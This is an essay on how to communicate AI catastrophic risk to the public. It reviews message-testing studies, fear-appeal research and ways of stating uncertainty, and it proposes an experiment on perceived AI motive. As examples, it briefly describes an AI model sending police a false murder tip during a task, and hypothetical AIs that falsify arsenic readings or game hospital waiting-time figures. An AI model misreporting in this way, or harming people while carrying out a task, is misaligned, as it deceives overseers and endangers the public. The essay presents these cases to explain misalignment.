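In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Jobs did best, followed by children. Existential risk had the lowest average and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

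The method was maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages, and the person had to pick the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. A simple way to score a message is to take the number of times people pick it as best, subtract the number of times they pick it as worst, and divide by the number of times they see it. If people see a message 1,000 times and pick it as best 300 times and as worst 200 times, it scores 0.1.

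Every question produces one best and one worst, so these scores average about zero however persuasive the messages are. They only rank the 18 messages against each other, so existential risk could come last and still be persuasive, just as jobs could come first without being persuasive. The test therefore shows that people found other messages more compelling than warnings about extinction, not that those warnings fail.

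The study also relied on people's predictions of their own behaviour, and the paper's focus groups give a reason to doubt the predictions about jobs. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad sentence could greatly affect a theme's result. A message about an AI therapist that made someone "doubt what's even real anymore" lowered the result for the whole mental health theme.

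Trippenbach and two of the other authors work for organisations that try to mobilise the public or win campaigns, and the paper recommends the strategy that its results favour. The data shouldn't be dismissed for this reason, but it would be good to have an independent team repeat the study.

Weapons of mass destruction, which bring hostile people to mind, came third in the results, behind two themes that don't require a villain. This suggests that malice matters less than whether people can picture the harm happening to them or their families, although the themes differ in many other ways.

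The main difficulty with using jobs and children to explain misalignment is that they are different subjects. A parent who wants age limits on chatbots hasn't learned anything about an AI that falsifies readings. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about nearer harms will lead to audits, liability rules and safety tests that also protect against catastrophes. As evidence of public interest, they note that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had been talking to a chatbot. They concede that campaigns about nearer harms could produce only parental controls.

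### Three minutes of reading

Warnings about catastrophe seemed to work very well in a small study by Noah Wilson, who does public outreach on AI risk. He gave each of 100 Americans one of four texts, which took about three minutes to read on average. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, including 21% who were "much more concerned", and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

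The texts covered expert opinion, the mechanism (illustrated with King Midas), an analogy and a story about gradually losing control. In the analogy, an eight-year-old inherits a $1 trillion company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some candidates only flatter the child and others scheme. The analogy explains well why good behaviour in an interview proves little, but the schemers reintroduce the idea of a villain. On average, concern rose most after the story (1.88 on Wilson's points scale) and least after the mechanism (1.24).

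Wilson says the differences between texts were not statistically significant (p = 0.18). With about 25 readers per text, the study was likely to detect a difference between two texts only if it was about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which would be very large for two short warnings. Wilson also found in conversation that explaining the mechanism often persuaded people who asked why a machine would ever become malicious. This explanation may work best on people who already have that question.

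The 79% figure is weak evidence because Wilson asked people how much the text had changed their concern. After three minutes of reading warnings, someone whose concern had stayed at 6 out of 10 might still say it had risen, because that is the polite answer and obviously the one the researcher hopes for. They may also misremember how concerned they were before. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family, who had a further reason to give the answer Wilson wanted.

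A control group would have shown how much the text itself raised concern. If people who read about gardening rated their concern at 5.8 on average and people who read about AI rated it at 6.1, the AI text raised concern by about 0.3, regardless of whether readers said it had changed them. Wilson's conclusion that the study "confirms" that outreach can shift public opinion is too strong. The Zurich experiments with news headlines had a control group, so they are better evidence that a short warning can change people's beliefs.

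*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey with a somewhat better design, which asked the same questions before and after a Harvard book event. The speaker was Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people whose answers were matched, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

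That makes the change look larger than it was. People chose between bands such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only jump from one band to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised it.

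This event had no control group either, the audience had chosen to attend, and the speaker helped write the paper. Still, the result seems to conflict with the view of Trippenbach and colleagues, who single out the book's title as the kind of message most people will dismiss. The result and their view could both hold, since people who spend an evening listening to the argument differ from people who see it on a poster.

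Even a well-measured change in concern may not lead to action. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages affected attitudes more than intentions. Only one study measured what people did, and in it, adding a fear appeal did not change how many got a tetanus vaccine.

### Pairing the threat with something to do

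A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by describing what could happen to them if they don't follow its advice. The communication researcher Kim Witte developed a well-known model of when this works, the extended parallel process model. In the account given by *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, the reaction depends on two judgements:

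1. How serious is the threat, and could it affect me?
2. Would the recommended action work, and could I do it?

People who see a serious threat and think they can do something useful about it try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. People who see a serious threat but nothing useful to do try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing it down or rejecting the message.

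A leaflet that says "AI could kill everyone and nobody knows how to stop it" invites the second reaction. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, distinguish between leaving out the remedy and casting doubt on it, and the leaflet casts doubt. That matters for AI because the articles about catastrophe in Hou's experiment lowered people's confidence in safety testing, one of the main remedies a campaigner would recommend.

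*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest test of such theories, combined 248 samples with a total of 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. The average was 0.43 when the message said people could take the recommended action or that it would work, and 0.21 when it said neither. Messages that asked for a single action, such as one vaccination, also did better than those that asked for a repeated one (0.43 against 0.21).

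The studies with and without such statements may have differed in other ways. But some studies compared the two kinds of message directly. In one, by Wong and Cappella, the threat had no effect (−0.01) when the message offered little hope of success and a large effect (0.81) when it offered more.

In the 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. So a campaigner who has explained that a misaligned AI could kill a great many people probably gains nothing from describing how they would die.

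Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people reject extinction messages partly because they don't want to think about death. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions from the same theory and found support for none of them. But when researchers measured the effect on the same day, it averaged 0.16 for messages that used the word "death" and 0.34 for the others. Tannenbaum and colleagues treat these averages as equal because their margins of error overlap slightly. That is a strict test for a difference, so messages about death may be slightly less effective.

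Two old studies in the collection are suggestive. In the 1965 study, a threat to the listener's family had a large effect (0.84) and a threat to the nation had almost none (0.01), though each result came from fewer than 30 people. In the 1974 study, fear appeals about marijuana had no effect, but one about a fictional drug had a very large effect (1.66). People may be easier to influence when they have no opinion yet, which would fit the newcomers at Harvard.

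Researchers and institutions still disagree about whether fear appeals work. Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* found that strong fear with little hope of success produced the most defensive reactions, while Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Both findings can be true, because some readers can become defensive even if the average reader is slightly persuaded. *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018) concludes that the evidence doesn't support any positive effects. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, but the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work.

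Even if fear appeals work for health, AI is a harder case. About four in five of Tannenbaum's samples concerned health, where people can often protect themselves, for example by booking an appointment. No one person can make AI safe, and promising that one email will save the world would be as false as saying that the AI hates us. The most a message can honestly offer is something like "Ask your representative to support independent safety tests, which catch some problems before release."

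### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Campaigners may worry that admitting how much experts disagree will make people stop listening. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) found in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* that the effect depends on how the message expresses the uncertainty.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a number, such as how many people in Britain were unemployed. Some saw only the number, some also saw a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000"), and some also read that there was uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Trust in the number averaged 4.52 out of 7 among people who saw only the number, 4.31 among those who saw the range and 3.51 among those who read the statement in words. Across four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations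 and had practically no effect on trust in the source. An explicit statement in words lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21.

The researchers then tried a range in a real article on the BBC News website, and among 1,531 readers it didn't reliably lower trust in either the figure or the statisticians. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same for COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people. Adding the word "estimated" didn't lower trust, but mainly because people didn't seem to notice it, so it is a poor way to be honest about uncertainty.

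All these numbers described the present, and their ranges were fairly narrow. The BBC article put unemployment between 3.7% and 4.1%. Expert estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are forecasts, which people may treat differently, and they range from almost 0 to 99%. A range that wide may also lead people to think that nobody knows anything.

It is probably better to report what a particular group thought. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median was 5%, but some much higher estimates raised the mean to 16.2%. Kestin and Soares cite this survey even though its figures are far below their own audience's. A campaigner who does the same has a less dramatic message, but opponents can't later accuse them of hiding the lower number.

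### Fair emphasis or manipulation

People react more strongly to vivid stories and to dangers with someone to blame. They disagree about whether it is fair for a campaigner to pick true facts because they have both features.

Those who defend using a vivid example argue that every message has to put something first, and that choosing a dry one may leave people less worried than the evidence warrants. If people neglect indifferent threats because of how human attention works, they say, a vivid example only corrects for that neglect.

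Those who object argue that the campaigner is using a known weakness to get around people's judgement instead of informing it. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* notes similar ethical concerns about health campaigns that deliberately evoke fear. The technique also works just as well for false causes. An AI company could use vivid stories about cured children to argue against safety rules, and a campaigner who uses the same method would have little basis for objecting.

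Much of the disagreement depends on whether the emphasis moves people's beliefs closer to the evidence or past it. That is hard to judge for AI, because nobody knows how worried people ought to be. But there is a fairly good argument against portraying an indifferent AI as malicious. In Ames and Fiske's river experiment, people who read about an unintended shortage added up the costs almost correctly, while those who read about a deliberate one arrived at totals that were far too high. If that pattern holds for AI, making an indifferent AI sound hostile would lead people to overestimate the harm rather than correct an underestimate.

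Four questions can help to separate fair emphasis from manipulation:

1. Is each claim true?
2. Is the overall impression true?
3. Does the message state the uncertainty?
4. Would readers object if they learned why the writer chose this wording?

The second question reveals problems that the first misses. "An AI sent police false information about a murder" is true, but many readers will imagine detectives chasing the wrong suspect. An honest message also has to state that the tip never reached the investigators.

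The fourth question is whether people would mind hearing the reasons behind the message. Few would mind hearing "We started with a real case because examples are easier to remember," but most would mind hearing "We said it wants to hurt you because hostile threats get more attention." Talking about children to win rules against extinction is a borderline case. Parents might feel used if they learned that the campaigners cared only about extinction, but not if the campaigners cared about both and said so.

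A campaigner can put this question to 20 people by showing them a draft, explaining the choices behind it and asking whether they feel misled. Their answers can't replace the first three questions, because some people dislike all persuasion and others forgive any lie in a good cause.

### Rewriting a villain

The left column below is an invented villain message, split into parts. Read from top to bottom, the middle column is an accurate replacement.

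| Villain message | Accurate message | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Rogue AI is coming for us." | "AI systems sometimes do harm while trying to finish a task." | Describes behaviour that developers have documented, instead of an attack. |
| "It has already lied to the police about a murder." | "In July 2026, an AI company asked its model to make up tasks on random web pages and carry them out. The model sent the police a false tip about a murder. It went to spam and never reached investigators." | "Lied" implies a wish to deceive, which nobody has shown. The last sentence stops readers from imagining a ruined investigation. |
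| "Soon it will wipe us out." | "More capable systems could do far more damage. In 2023, half of the AI researchers in one survey put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster at 5% or less, but some put it much higher." | Replaces a prediction with a possibility, and gives the uncertainty as numbers from a named group and year. |
| "The tech bosses don't care if you die." | "Companies make money by releasing these systems, so someone independent should check that they are safe." | We can establish a conflict of interest but not what executives feel. |
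| "Stop the machines before it's too late!" | "Ask your representative to support independent safety tests before release. Tests won't catch everything, but they can catch some problems." | Asks for one action that suits the threat, without overstating what it can do. |

The accurate version is several times longer, which is a disadvantage on a poster. If only one sentence fits, "An AI can do great harm without wanting to" passes the first two questions, as long as readers take "can" to mean "could".

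### A trial that changes only the motive

Researchers could turn the story of the treatment works into a full trial of motive by giving everyone the same opening:

"An AI system ran a town's water treatment works. For three weeks it reported arsenic levels far below the true levels, and 1,000 people fell ill. The company had tested the system for six months before installing it. Engineers think the same system would be just as likely to do this again in another town."

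One more sentence would then explain the AI's behaviour, and each participant would see only one version:

| Version | What the AI was trying to do | What it knew |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Keep the reported level low | It didn't know that anyone would fall ill |
| Indifferent | Keep the reported level low | It knew that people would fall ill and gave this no weight |
| Hostile | Make people fall ill | It knew that people would fall ill |

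The accidental and indifferent versions differ in what the AI knew about the illness, while the indifferent and hostile versions differ in what it wanted. This lets the researchers separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of malice, which most earlier experiments on intent could not do.

The researchers should measure several things separately:

- **Fear:** how likely another poisoning seems, how bad it would be and how afraid people feel
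- **Anger:** at the AI and at the company
- **Policy support:** which rules people prefer and how they rank AI against other issues
- **Behaviour:** whether people use a link to write to their representative
- **Understanding:** whether people can predict what might go wrong in a new case

The last measure needs a new case because someone can remember the story without understanding misalignment. The researchers could describe an AI that a hospital uses to shorten its reported waiting times. A participant who understands the problem might predict that the AI would remove patients from the list without treating them, while one who has learned only that AIs are evil might predict that it would attack the patients. Markers who don't know which version each person read should score the answers.

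At the end of the study, the researchers should also ask participants how much the AI wanted people to fall ill and how likely it was to do this again. Some of Giner-Sorolla and Maitner's participants suspected malice in groups described as indifferent, and participants in this study might too. If people think the hostile AI is more likely to cause harm again, despite what the engineers say, the study still has the aiming confound.

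The trial has to be large because the effect may be small. The average effect of a fear appeal compared with a weaker message or none was 0.29 standard deviations, so two versions of one warning might well differ by only half as much, or about 0.15. If ratings of fear on a 7-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.6, that would be about a quarter of a point. The number of people needed in each group, or arm, is roughly

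*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.15² = 15.68 / 0.0225 ≈ 697

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). So the trial needs about 700 people per arm, or 2,100 in all. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many people.

These figures hold only if the researchers name one main comparison in advance, presumably hostile against indifferent. To test all three pairs equally and correct for multiple comparisons, they need about 930 people per arm. They should also allow for exclusions. Hou and colleagues excluded 85 of 900 people, mostly for failing a reading test, and at that rate the researchers would have to recruit about 2,320 to keep 2,100. The reading test should come before the sentence about motive. Otherwise, one version might lose more people than another, and the groups would no longer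 be comparable.

A result close to zero would also be informative. With 700 people per arm, the margin of error is about 0.1 standard deviations either way, so the researchers could conclude that malice adds very little. They should repeat the main questions two weeks later, because a difference that disappears by then hardly matters to a campaign. They should also tell all participants at the end that the story was invented.

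Even if the hostile version frightened people most, that wouldn't justify using it, because it would fail the first question of the honesty check. The result would show how much public concern a campaigner gives up by being honest.

### Signs that a message is failing

A cheap way to catch problems before a large trial is to ask a few readers to explain the message in their own words. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes three defensive reactions to frightening messages that Janis and Feshbach identified in 1953: people stop paying attention, turn on the person who is warning them, or forget or play down the threat. *Appeal to fear in health care* doesn't deal with AI, but all three are easy to recognise in a conversation about it. Other failures concern what people believe afterwards:

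- The reader has pictured a villain. Asked what the AI wants, they say it hates people or mention *Terminator*.
- The reader thinks a machine without feelings is harmless. They ask why it would bother to hurt anyone.
- The reader thinks the problem is a badly worded instruction. They suggest telling the AI not to cheat.
- The reader blames only the executives. They expect the danger to end when the company gets a new boss.
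- The reader has become too certain. They say that disaster is inevitable, or give a far higher probability than any source in the message.
- The reader wants the wrong remedy. They ask for longer prison sentences for hackers.
- The reader is frightened but sees nothing to do. They make a joke, change the subject or say that it's out of their hands.
- The test is flattering the message. People say it changed their minds, but they answer questions about AI in the same way as people who never read it.
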